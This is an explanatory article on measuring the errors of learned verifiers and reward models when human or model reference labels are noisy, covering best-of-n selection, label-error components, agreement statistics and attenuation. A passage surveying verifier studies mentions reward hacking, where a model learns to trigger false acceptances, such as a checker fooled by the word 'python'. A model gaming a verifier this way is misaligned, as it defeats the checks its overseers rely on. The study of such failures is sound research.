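# Measuring a Learned Verifier's Errors When the Reference Labels Are Themselves Noisy

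## What a verifier's errors are and why their shape matters

A language model can give many answers of varying quality to the same question. People cannot grade them all, so developers train a second model to do it. This *learned verifier* gives each answer a score, or accepts or rejects it. Developers use verifiers to choose among answers, to filter data, and to supply the reward when they train a language model further by trial and error. Verifiers make mistakes in all these uses. Measuring those mistakes requires a reference, usually a set of labels from people or other models, and those labels also contain mistakes.

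The most common learned verifier is the *reward model*. Most reward models learn from pairwise preferences: an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until the marked responses tend to get the higher numbers. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

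P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

In the Bradley-Terry formula, equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) presents one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every response has a fixed utility, every annotator perceives that utility with a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow one logistic distribution for all prompts and responses. The formula is therefore also a strict theory of label error, in which annotators are no more erratic on a hard medical question than on a request for a limerick.

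The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of both responses to a prompt leaves the probability unchanged, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Training on such data therefore does not determine the general level of the scores on any one prompt.

### Best-of-n, and two errors in one gap

*Best-of-n* selection means sampling n outputs for a prompt and keeping the one with the highest verifier score. Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence summary of a news report and the system drafts four. Each draft has a true quality T, the property that the verifier should track; nobody observes it directly. The verifier gives the draft a score S, and a human rater gives it a gold label G. A simple model connects the three:

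S = a + bT + e

G = T + d

Here a is a constant offset, b sets the scale of the scores, e is the verifier error and d is the label error. In the table a is 0 and b is 1, and all ratings run from 0 to 10.

| Draft | T | S | G | e | d | S − G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 7 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 6 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 8 | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

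Best-of-4 returns draft B, which has a true quality of 6, although draft A has a true quality of 8. An auditor who sees only S and G would find no verifier error on A, because the verifier and the rater both scored it one point too low. The auditor would also attribute a three-point error on C to the verifier, although the rater made the mistake, and would conclude that best-of-4 should have returned C.

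In general the observed gap, or *residual*, is

S − G = a + (b − 1)T + e − d

so even an auditor who knew a and b would be left with e − d. Collecting more outputs with one label each does not help. Suppose that e and d are independent of T and of each other. The data then supply two variances and a covariance:

Var(S) = b²Var(T) + Var(e)

Var(G) = Var(T) + Var(d)

Cov(S, G) = b·Var(T)

These three equations have four unknowns. Suppose an auditor with a million labelled outputs finds that both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5. These values are consistent with perfect labels, with b = 0.5 and a verifier error variance of 0.75, but also with a perfect verifier, with b = 2, Var(T) = 0.25 and a label error variance of 0.75. If T and both errors follow normal distributions, the auditor cannot use any other statistic of the data to distinguish the two explanations, and needs outside information,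 such as a second, independent set of labels for the same outputs.

Gold labels come in three kinds. Human labels are ratings or votes. For example, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 16,038 votes by 6,120 people from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. Model labels come from another AI system. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models and treated each in turn as the ground truth for evaluating the other nine. Executable tests produce labels by running a program against unit tests or comparing a final answer with an answer key.

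All three kinds can be wrong. Even a mechanical checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*. Where no test exists, the evaluator usually relies on human approval, which the reward model also learned from. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that failures of training and evaluation will then be correlated.

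### The components of noise structure

The variance of e is one fact about it among several. The *noise structure* of a verifier is the size, bias, tail shape and dependence of its errors. It has these components:

- *Constant bias.* The verifier gives every answer two points too many.
- *Random scatter.* Two equally good summaries get 6.8 and 7.3, for no reason that any feature of the text would explain.
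- *Scatter that varies with quality.* The verifier is consistent on competent proofs and erratic on nonsense, so that some nonsense gets a top score.
- *Extreme errors.* An AI judge approves a response that consists of a single colon, a case that Gupta and Joshi cite from the literature.
- *Errors tied to a prompt or a style.* The verifier marks down a correct answer because it begins "I'm not entirely sure, but".

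*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on hedged answers of that sort and found that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer carried the hedge. The paper also used a language model to pad correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. An older reward model preferred the correct solution to a wrong answer far more often when the solution was padded than when it was concise. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for length, made the opposite error and scored the padded solutions lower. The same stylistic feature can therefore raise e in one verifier and lower it in another.

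Errors can also cluster by prompt. Gupta and Joshi report a study of answer checkers in which failures on eight answers to the same prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.53. A correlation of 0 would mean that failures are independent, and 1 that all eight answers fail or pass together. The shared difficulty of a prompt may account for part of the correlation. Clustering matters when counting errors because eight mistakes on one prompt are weaker evidence than eight mistakes on eight prompts.

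Their survey covers 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, and its main conclusion is that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but wrong acceptances that the language model can learn to trigger can ruin it. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. These results do not carry over directly to best-of-n, which involves no learning. But best-of-n still picks the highest-scoring answer from a pool, and an answer can have a high score because e is large.

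### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

People who evaluate reward models mostly report pairwise accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of pairs of outputs to the same prompt that the reward model orders the same way as the true reward. A verifier with 100% accuracy orders every pair correctly, so it also finds the best answer in best-of-n. Below 100%, we can't tell from the accuracy alone which pairs the verifier gets wrong.

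A verifier that only accepts or rejects makes the point in exact numbers. Let p be the share of correct answers among the samples, α the false-accept rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) and β the false-reject rate (the share of correct answers rejected). The verifier then accepts a share q = (1 − p)α + p(1 − β) of all answers. Best-of-n picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all n if there are none. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, a 2026 paper on verifiers that grade reasoning step by step, derives the probability that the pick is correct:

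[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] · p(1 − β)/q + (1 − q)ⁿ · pβ/(1 − q)

Take a task on which 20% of the samples are correct. A strict verifier accepts no wrong answers but rejects half of the correct ones (α = 0, β = 0.5). A lenient verifier accepts all the correct answers and one in eight of the wrong ones (α = 0.125, β = 0). Each gives the right verdict on 90% of the samples, yet the formula yields quite different results for them:

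| n | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 42% | 51% |
| 16 | 84% | 66% |
| 64 | over 99% | 67% |

The strict verifier accepts only correct answers, but with few samples it often accepts none, and the choice is then random. With many samples it nearly always accepts at least one. One in three answers that the lenient verifier accepts is wrong, however many samples are drawn. The two verifiers are equally accurate, and a trial at n = 4 ranks them in the wrong order for deployment at n = 16.

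*Majority of the Bests* (2025) states that best-of-n with a verifier that gives numerical scores succeeds only if the highest-scored correct answer outscores the highest-scored wrong one. As n grows, the result depends increasingly on the extreme scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 samples, about half of the selection weight falls on the top 1% of scores, whereas pairwise accuracy averages over all of them. They also simulated verifiers whose scores varied most for the worst answers. In one case, best-of-n got worse as n rose, even though rank accuracy was still 0.828.

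Published reward models show something similar. In the benchmark of Frick and colleagues, the reward models ArmoRM and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward have the same mean accuracy, 0.61, over five sets of tasks with checkable answers. On Python programming, ArmoRM's accuracy is 0.54 and Nemotron's is 0.49, no better than chance. Gui and colleagues reused the same public pool of answers and found that best-of-32 with Nemotron returned correct programs 7.6 percentage points less often than picking at random. In this case, a breakdown of accuracy by task would have been enough to show the risk.

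Researchers disagree about how badly accuracy misleads in practice. Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between a reward model's accuracy and its best-of-n performance, but also found that models of similar accuracy could give quite different results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy scores on its benchmark strongly predict best-of-n performance. Gui and colleagues, who built a statistic specifically for the top of the score range, concede that plain rank accuracy was about as good at predicting where a cap on n would help. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to sort strong verifiers from weak ones, but a poor way to choose between two of similar strength or to decide how large n should be.

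Average squared error is also an unreliable measure of how well a verifier ranks responses. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still have an arbitrarily large squared error, and that a small squared error does not guarantee a low rate of misordered pairs. The simplest example of the first result is a constant bias, which increases the squared error without changing any choice.

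### Variation between prompts and within a prompt

A bias that varies between prompts but is the same for every answer to a given prompt is equally harmless to best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt. If the verifier overrates every answer to a question by three points, their ranking doesn't change.

Most summary statistics mix errors in comparing answers across prompts with errors in ranking answers to the same prompt. Suppose an easy prompt has two answers of true quality 8 and 9, which the verifier scores 9 and 8, and a hard prompt has two answers of true quality 2 and 3, which it scores 3 and 2. The verifier ranks the worse answer higher on both prompts, but the correlation between score and quality over the four answers is still 0.95, because the easy prompt's answers score much higher than the hard prompt's.

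*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four candidate answers each. The verifier was GPT-5, prompted to rate answers from 0 to 100, and the gold labels were quality scores that came with the data. Landesberg split each score and label into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% in the labels. The correlation between score and label was 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts. Best-of-4 captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random pick.

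Ties explain part of this poor result. The judge used only about 20 distinct values and gave identical scores to two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. If four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 all get the same score, a random pick among them has an expected quality of about 0.74. The overall correlation also depended on the choice of candidates. It rose from 0.47 to 0.82 when Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the pool, although the judge was no better at telling the plausible answers apart. Five other judges, tested on 500 prompts, all had a higher correlation overall than within prompts, though the best of them, GPT-5.2, still reached 0.70 within prompts and achieved 69% of the possible improvement.

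Overall correlation is useful to someone who compares whole systems by their average score over many prompts, or who accepts every answer above a fixed threshold, because both uses need scores that are comparable across prompts. Best-of-n depends instead on the within-prompt correlation, which is also the figure that label error can distort most. Landesberg acknowledges that the gold labels in this study are themselves proxies for true quality. Only 19% of their variance lies within prompts, and errors that labellers make independently on each answer fall mostly into that share. If such errors amounted to a tenth of the labels' total variance, they would make up about half of the variance within prompts. Label error may therefore account for some of the gap between 0.27 and a perfect correlation, but the published figures are not enough to determine how much.

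## How human and model gold labels go wrong

The reason the existing labels are wrong determines whether more labels would show how much of Landesberg's gap comes from label error. An output may be so ambiguous that most annotators misread it, one annotator may grade more strictly than the rest, and any annotator can make an occasional mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes with a model of measurement error that psychologists and survey researchers have long applied to tests and questionnaires.

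### Three sources of label error

In this model, the label that an annotator gives an output on one occasion is

G = T + h + u + m

so the label error d is the sum h + u + m. The components are:

- *Item difficulty (h)* comes from the output itself and affects all annotators alike. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves open whether the bird or the cage talks.
- *Stable tendency (u)* belongs to the annotator. Someone without medical knowledge rejects a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, and rejects it again on a second reading.
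- *Momentary inconsistency (m)* changes from one occasion to the next. An annotator accepts the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it in a later session because of fatigue or distraction.

For labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", the components add up on a log-odds scale to raise or lower the odds that the annotator picks the right label.

Chew and colleagues tested the model on VariErr, a dataset of 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and explained why. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed the pooled labels and explanations in a blinded round. One analysis treated the consensus label as correct and counted every label that differed from it as an error. An item one standard deviation harder than average had about 2.1 times the usual odds of a wrong label.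 The factor was 1.35 for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average and 1.25 for a labelling round.

Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. But the researchers used the annotation patterns to identify ambiguity, so part of this link comes from how they identified it. Sentence length and word overlap barely predicted wrong labels.

These effects are real but leave most of the variation unexplained. A logistic model has a built-in residual variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The estimated variances were 0.55 for items, 0.09 for annotators and 0.05 for rounds, so items account for about 14% of the total, and annotators and rounds together for less than 4%. The remainder includes interactions between particular annotators and particular items, as well as slips on single items, since the round effect captures only changes that affect a whole round.

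### What a second label reveals

Suppose two annotators label the same output independently. The difference between their labels is

G₁ − G₂ = (u₁ − u₂) + (m₁ − m₂)

Comparing replicate labels of the same item cancels out the item's true quality and difficulty. The comparison therefore measures how much annotators disagree with one another and with themselves, but it can't detect a mistake they all make.

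| Component of label error | Second label from another annotator | Second label from the same annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty (h) | hidden | hidden |
| Stable tendency (u) | revealed | hidden |
| Momentary inconsistency (m) | revealed | revealed, unless the annotator remembers the first label |

In the example of the four news summaries, Draft C had a true quality of 5 and a gold label of 8. If the rater was generous or in a hurry, a second rater would probably give a lower score. But if the draft contains an invented quotation that reads well, the second rater may also give it an 8, and the two labels will match even though both are three points too high.

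Averaging has the same limit. With k labels from different annotators, the error variance of the average is

Var(h) + [Var(u) + Var(m)]/k

If each component has a variance of 1, a single label has an error variance of 3, and the average of ten labels has an error variance of 1.2. Adding more labels never brings it below 1. A tendency that all the annotators share, such as a liking for long answers, behaves like item difficulty, and averaging doesn't remove it either.

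The effect of an annotator's stable tendency on best-of-n depends on which answers that person labels. An annotator who marks every output one point low does no harm if they rate all the answers to a prompt, but the same habit adds noise to comparisons when different people rate different answers.

### Measuring agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand, but annotators who label at random will also agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

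κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both annotators kept their overall label frequencies but assigned labels at random. Suppose two annotators each accept 90 of 100 answers and agree on 90. Random assignment would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If each had accepted 50 answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

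When two annotators accept equally often, kappa equals the correlation between their verdicts. A value of 0.44 then means that the two sets of labels have 44% of their variance in common. Kappa depends on the pool of outputs as well as on the annotators. If nearly all the answers are correct, there is little variance to detect, and even careful annotators get a low kappa. Comparing kappas from datasets with different shares of correct answers is therefore risky, and so is treating a low kappa as proof of carelessness.

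For numerical ratings the usual statistic is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC):

ICC = B / (B + W)

B is the variance between outputs in their underlying average rating, and W is the variance between ratings of the same output. Because the error h is the same for every annotator, B includes it along with true quality, T. If h is unrelated to T, then B = Var(T) + Var(h), but only Var(T) counts as signal in reliability (λ). If Var(T) = 1, Var(h) = 0.5 and W = 0.5, the ICC is 0.75, but only half of the variance in the labels comes from true quality. An ICC or a kappa measures how well another annotator would reproduce the labels. It equals reliability only when annotators have no mistakes in common.

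### Agreement on AI outputs

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a benchmark of 5,211 pairs of responses to questions about images. For long answers, the researchers hired experts at $250 an hour through the data company Surge AI and had three of them judge each item. In pilot rounds, all three gave the same verdict on correctness for 61% of the items, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin. The figure rose to 75% after the researchers improved the instructions.

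When three annotators split two to one on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees. Unanimity of 0.61 therefore corresponds to pairwise agreement of 0.74, and unanimity of 0.75 corresponds to pairwise agreement of 0.83. If all the experts erred independently and at the same rate on every item, this rise in agreement would mean that the flip rate fell from about 15% to about 9%.

Some of that gain came from changing the question. The new instructions were to count major omissions as errors and to concentrate on major, objective faults. During the pilot, some annotators had objected to points that nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor in a photograph was water or oil. After the change, T meant "free of major errors and omissions", which is narrower than "free of errors" and easier to judge consistently. Despite the higher agreement, these labels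 would be little help to an auditor who wants to know whether a verifier detects small errors.

The experts also compared responses, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 0.63 to 0.75. Yasunaga and colleagues then dropped every pair on which the three experts gave three different answers or the majority called a tie. The remaining labels are probably less noisy than one would expect from 0.75 agreement, but the filtering also removed many of the close comparisons that best-of-n selection requires.

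Raters agree less when the criteria are more subjective. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked language models to state in one sentence what a speaker meant in an interview with a mathematics teacher. Four trained raters scored 60 of these sentences from 1 to 5, with three raters for each sentence. The ICC of a single rating was 0.545 for accuracy and 0.492 for both nuance and coherence. So roughly half of the variance in one rater's scores came from differences in sentence quality that other raters also saw. Averaging the three ratings raised the ICC to between 0.744 and 0.782, in line with the standard formula for k ratings, k·ICC/(1 + (k − 1)·ICC).

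Even these values may overstate the labels' reliability. Han and colleagues used a version of the ICC that ignores constant differences in strictness, which is appropriate when the same people rate every item. In this study the three raters changed from sentence to sentence, so a strict rater lowered only some of the averages. Each of the 60 sentences also interpreted a different excerpt, so the ICC includes differences between excerpts, which are irrelevant to best-of-n. If those differences made up half of the variance that raters agree on, an overall ICC of 0.5 would correspond to only 0.33 within a single excerpt.

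### Labels from models

Labels from a language model contain the same components as human labels, but in different proportions. With random sampling switched off, the model usually gives the same label when asked twice, so momentary inconsistency nearly disappears. Its stable tendencies remain, and one model often labels the whole dataset, with no second annotator to compare it against and reveal them.

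The study of interview excerpts also used a model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave 59 of the 60 sentences the top score for coherence. A second run would probably have agreed with the first almost perfectly, but such uniform scores barely help to identify the better sentences. The judge's scores for faithfulness did vary, but they did not match the human ratings. One speaker had exclaimed, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot". A model interpreted this as astonishment, and the human raters gave the interpretation an average of 4.89. The judge gave it 2 because it added something that the speaker had not explicitly stated. Another excerpt included the words "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model interpreted the speaker as describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave that interpretation a 5, and the human raters gave it 2.22.

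The judge consistently favors literal wording, which raises some scores and lowers others, so it can change the ranking of answers to the same prompt. Such preferences are especially troublesome when the verifier has them too, because the judge and verifier then tend to make the same mistakes.

### When a model disagrees with the label

Most preference datasets have one label per comparison, so researchers cannot calculate agreement from them. Some look for suspicious labels with a model instead. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, report the following shares of possibly wrong labels:

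| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels examined | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The flags come from Cleanlab, an open-source program, rather than from the training method the paper proposes. In outline, Cleanlab trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. For each class, it averages the classifier's confidence in that class over the items that carry that label. It flags an item when the classifier's confidence in a class other than the item's label exceeds the average for that class. A flag therefore shows that the classifier confidently predicted a different label, and that prediction may be wrong.

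A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong, that the classifier makes its mistakes independently of the annotators, and that every disagreement counts as a flag:

| Classifier's true accuracy | Share of labels flagged | Share of flagged labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 34% | 21% |
| 95% | 14% | 68% |

The labels are equally good in all three rows, but a weak classifier flags far more of them than a stronger one, and most of its flags are false alarms. A flagged share of nearly 48%, as for SHP, could therefore mean either that almost half of the labels are wrong or that the classifier was hardly better than chance.

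The type of label may explain much of the difference between the datasets. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback contain ratings of individual responses, and PKU-SafeRLHF contains severity levels. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred. Pan and colleagues study reward models that predict a label from a single response. If the classifier behind the flags also saw single responses, it lacked the other response, which it needed to judge the labels in HH-RLHF and SHP. Suppose a response of quality 8 loses to one of quality 9, and in another pair a response of quality 4 beats one of quality 3. Both labels are right, but a classifier that sees only the 8 and the 4 will predict that the 8 won and the 4 lost.

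Label error can also exceed the flagged share, because a classifier trained on the labels learns the annotators' common mistakes. If annotators regularly preferred longer wrong answers to shorter correct ones, the classifier will predict the same choices and not flag them.

The paper's experiments do not show whether the flags are right. They add artificial flips to the training labels and keep the original test labels as the reference, so they measure how well a method handles flips of a known kind. A direct test would give independent annotators a random mixture of flagged and unflagged items, without telling them which is which, and compare the label error rates of the two groups. Until someone does this, deleting the flagged labels before auditing a verifier is risky. Deleting them removes cases where the classifier disagreed with people, so any verifier that resembles the classifier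 will look more accurate than it is.

### One true quality, or several

Disagreement counts as error only if there is a correct label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption that every label is a noisy sample of the same stable preference, so a majority vote over enough labels will approximate that preference. This is reasonable for a sum or a date but harder to defend for a choice between two letters of condolence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that preference data typically have no true label, because annotators may legitimately want different things. They define the target as the probability that a member of the population prefers the first response, and treat one annotator's label as a random draw from that population.

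Suppose a user asks how to turn down a friend's business proposal. Of 100 people, 60 prefer a blunt reply and 40 a gentle one. What the verifier ought to predict depends on the meaning of T:

| Meaning of T | The 40 minority labels | A verifier without error |
|---|---|---|
| One correct preference, found by majority | errors | prefers the blunt reply |
| Share of the population | accurate reports of a minority view | gives the blunt reply 60% |
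| Each person's own preference | correct for those 40 people | needs to know who is asking |

A verifier that gives the blunt reply a 95% chance of being preferred is right under the first definition, is 35 percentage points too confident under the second, and recommends the wrong reply to 40 people under the third. Its scores are the same in all three cases, so an auditor cannot determine how large e is without defining T.

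*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin et al., 2024) measured a reward model against the second definition. Three annotators looked at 150 pairs of responses and estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response. The reward model's predictions correlated with the average estimate at 0.802 on prompts with a single correct answer and 0.572 on prompts with several. The reward model is now old, and the gap is not due to it alone. The 44 single-answer pairs came mostly from datasets it had trained on, while about a third of the other 106 pairs did not. On pairs from the datasets it had trained on, the correlations were 0.835 and 0.691 respectively. The annotators' estimates, which are the gold labels here, also contain errors, and those errors may well be larger on matters of taste.

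Labels from different people are often consistent with both real differences in preference and careless labeling. Suppose 70% of annotators choose response A over response B. They may all have read carefully, with 30% of people preferring B. Liu and colleagues describe another possibility, in which annotators sometimes label carefully and sometimes toss a coin. Everyone may then prefer A, with 40% of the labels given carefully and 60% at random, since 0.4 + 0.6/2 is also 0.7. Two annotators would agree 58% of the time in either case. Asking the same people again separates the two explanations. Careful annotators with settled preferences would repeat their choices, while those who sometimes toss a coin would contradict themselves 42% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore propose monitoring annotators by their self-consistency instead of their agreement with an expert.

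In VariErr, annotators took a second look at their own labels. When Chew and colleagues counted a label as wrong only if its own author later rejected it, a typical error rate was about 7%, compared with about 18% when they judged labels against the consensus. This change almost eliminated the differences between items and made the differences between annotators large. Ambiguous items had been the main source of error against the consensus, but now had slightly lower odds of error. Annotators tended to stand by their readings of ambiguous sentences even when others disagreed.

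The researchers conclude that the data fit individual truths better than a single truth, but their own diagnostic gives weaker support for this. They modelled which annotators accepted whose labels, and proposed that if truths were individual, acceptance should vary far more between labellers and between particular pairs of people than between items. The estimated variances were 0.02 for labellers and 0.23 for pairs, but 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was for how readily each person accepted labels in general, which may reflect strictness rather than a different idea of the truth. With only four annotators, a mixture of item difficulty and personal standards seems the safer reading. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that two people may regularly agree because they use the same faulty shortcut.

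A third possibility is that an annotator has no preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, then gave unrelated answers months later. They looked for annotators with highly inconsistent ratings in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Very different ratings of routine greetings, for example, suggest that an annotator is just filling in the form. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

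Those figures show that the labels depend heavily on who stays in the pool, but not that the new majority is right. If a panel is split 8 to 7 and four members leave at random, the majority switches about a third of the time, so the 18.6% is best compared with the result of removing the same number of annotators at random. Chance explains a systematic shift in the mean less well, and Ghafouri and colleagues describe the inconsistency as biased in a particular direction. They do not extend the criticism to all preference data, and accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

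Annotators can also label consistently while answering different questions. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will repeat the same labels, so their disagreement will look like a difference in values. Clearer instructions can remove this disagreement but would not remove a real difference in preferences. To find out which it is, researchers need to follow individual annotators across many items, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that preference datasets do not reliably include annotators' identities. Without those identities, an auditor cannot distinguish a strict annotator from a careless one or from one with different tastes.

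## How label noise distorts correlations and residuals, and how to correct them

The simplest label error is independent noise, where the rater's mistake on an answer is unrelated to the answer's true quality and to the verifier's mistake on it. This noise makes a verifier look worse than it is on most measures, but by a predictable amount that an auditor can estimate and remove with a second label for each answer.

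The earlier model still applies: the verifier's score is S = a + bT + e and the gold label is G = T + d. The calculations also need the *reliability* of the labels:

λ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(d))

Reliability is the share of the variance in the labels that comes from true quality. It ranges from 0 for labels that are pure noise to 1 for perfect labels. Chew and colleagues trace the definition to classical test theory, which psychologists use for test scores.

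Suppose the true quality of a set of answers has a variance of 1. The raters' errors have a variance of 0.5, so the labels have a variance of 1.5 and λ is two thirds. The verifier's score rises by one point, on average, for each one-point rise in true quality (b = 1), and its errors have a variance of 0.4, so its scores have a variance of 1.4.

### Slopes, correlations and residuals

An auditor who could see T would regress S on T, which means fitting the straight line that best predicts the score from the true quality. The slope of that line is b. With labels in place of T, the slope is

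Cov(S, G)/Var(G) = b·Var(T)/(Var(T) + Var(d)) = bλ

The label error leaves the covariance unchanged because it is unrelated to the score, but it increases the variance of the labels in the denominator. Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. The correlation shrinks for the same reason, though by a smaller factor:

r(S, G) = b·Var(T)/√(Var(S)·Var(G)) = r(S, T)·√λ

The residual variance, which is the variance of the scores around the line, goes up. A regression on true quality leaves only Var(e). A regression on the labels explains (bλ)²·Var(G) of the variance in the scores, which equals b²λ·Var(T), and leaves

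Var(S) − b²λ·Var(T) = Var(e) + b²·Var(T)·(1 − λ)

In the example, the figures are as follows:

| Measure | Against true quality | Against gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score | 1 | 0.667 |
| Correlation | 0.845 | 0.690 |
| Residual variance of the score | 0.4 | 0.733 |

The extra 0.333 of residual variance comes from answers that have the same label but differ in true quality. The verifier responds correctly to those differences, but those correct responses end up in the regression residual as apparent error. An auditor who takes 0.733 as the verifier's error variance overstates it by more than 80%. The raw gap S − G has an even larger variance, Var(e) + Var(d), or 0.9.

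*An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an old textbook, derives the shrinkage of the correlation and points out that adding observations does not remove it.

Random noise does not bias the average gap between score and label if the raters' errors average zero. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 configurations of language-model judges with 4,501 ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks, made on a nine-point scale by workers with experience in the relevant occupations. Every configuration's average score differed from the workers' average by more than chance would explain. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the responses 3.23 points lower on average than the workers did. Random mistakes by the workers can't produce such a gap, but it could arise if they all tended to rate too generously.

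Measures of spread are less reliable because noise widens the spread of the workers' ratings, which can make a judge seem to use too little of the scale. The scores of another judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had a standard deviation 0.83 times that of the ratings. The ratio to the standard deviation of true quality is 0.83/√λ, which is above 1 if λ is below 0.69. Lyu and Thompson had only one rating per response, so they could not estimate λ for single ratings.

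Label noise affects comparisons between verifiers less, because noise in a given set of labels shrinks every verifier's correlation by the same factor. Lyu and Thompson also trained a simple statistical model on the words in each response, using other workers' ratings. Its rank correlation with the workers was 0.229, compared with 0.263 for the best judge. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but independent label noise can hardly explain why such a simple model came within 13% of the best judge.

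### An unbiased verifier that appears biased

Plotting the gap S − G against the label G can make an unbiased verifier look biased. The slope of the plot is bλ − 1, which is −1/3 in the example even though the verifier is unbiased at every level of quality.

If T and d follow normal distributions, the true quality of answers labelled 3 points above the mean averages only 2 points above it, because raters' errors raised some of the labels. The verifier correctly scores these answers 2 points above the mean, so it appears to underrate them by a point. Answers labelled 3 points below the mean likewise appear overrated by a point. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the verifier is too harsh on good work and too lenient on bad work.

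A verifier that really compresses the scale produces the same plot. With perfect labels and b = 2/3, the slope is again −1/3. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that model judges tend to avoid extreme categories, so real compression is a realistic possibility.

A second, independent label of each answer can distinguish the two cases. The auditor plots the gap between the score and the first label, S − G₁, against the second label, G₂. A high G₂ may still be partly due to error, but that error is unrelated to the error in G₁. The slope is therefore zero in the example, while a verifier that compresses the scale still produces a downward slope.

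### Predicting the label from the score

Regression in the opposite direction is less vulnerable to label noise. The slope for predicting G from S is

Cov(S, G)/Var(S) = b·Var(T)/Var(S)

Label error does not appear in this expression, so the slope is the same whether the auditor uses S to predict the noisy labels or T. In the example the slope is 0.714, so an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected true quality 1.43 points above average. The residual variance, however, increases by exactly Var(d), from 0.286 when the auditor predicts true quality to 0.786 when the auditor predicts labels.

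People who use best-of-n need this direction because they see the score and want to know the quality. Chen and colleagues also use it, in studying evaluations where a model judges many outputs and people label a small sample. They treat the human label as the truth, and their most efficient estimator of the average label depends on the expected human label at each judge score. For numerical ratings with independent errors that average zero, the expected label equals the expected true quality, so treating labels as the truth does not bias the estimated average. But an auditor who made the same assumption when measuring the judge would attribute all the residual variance to the judge.

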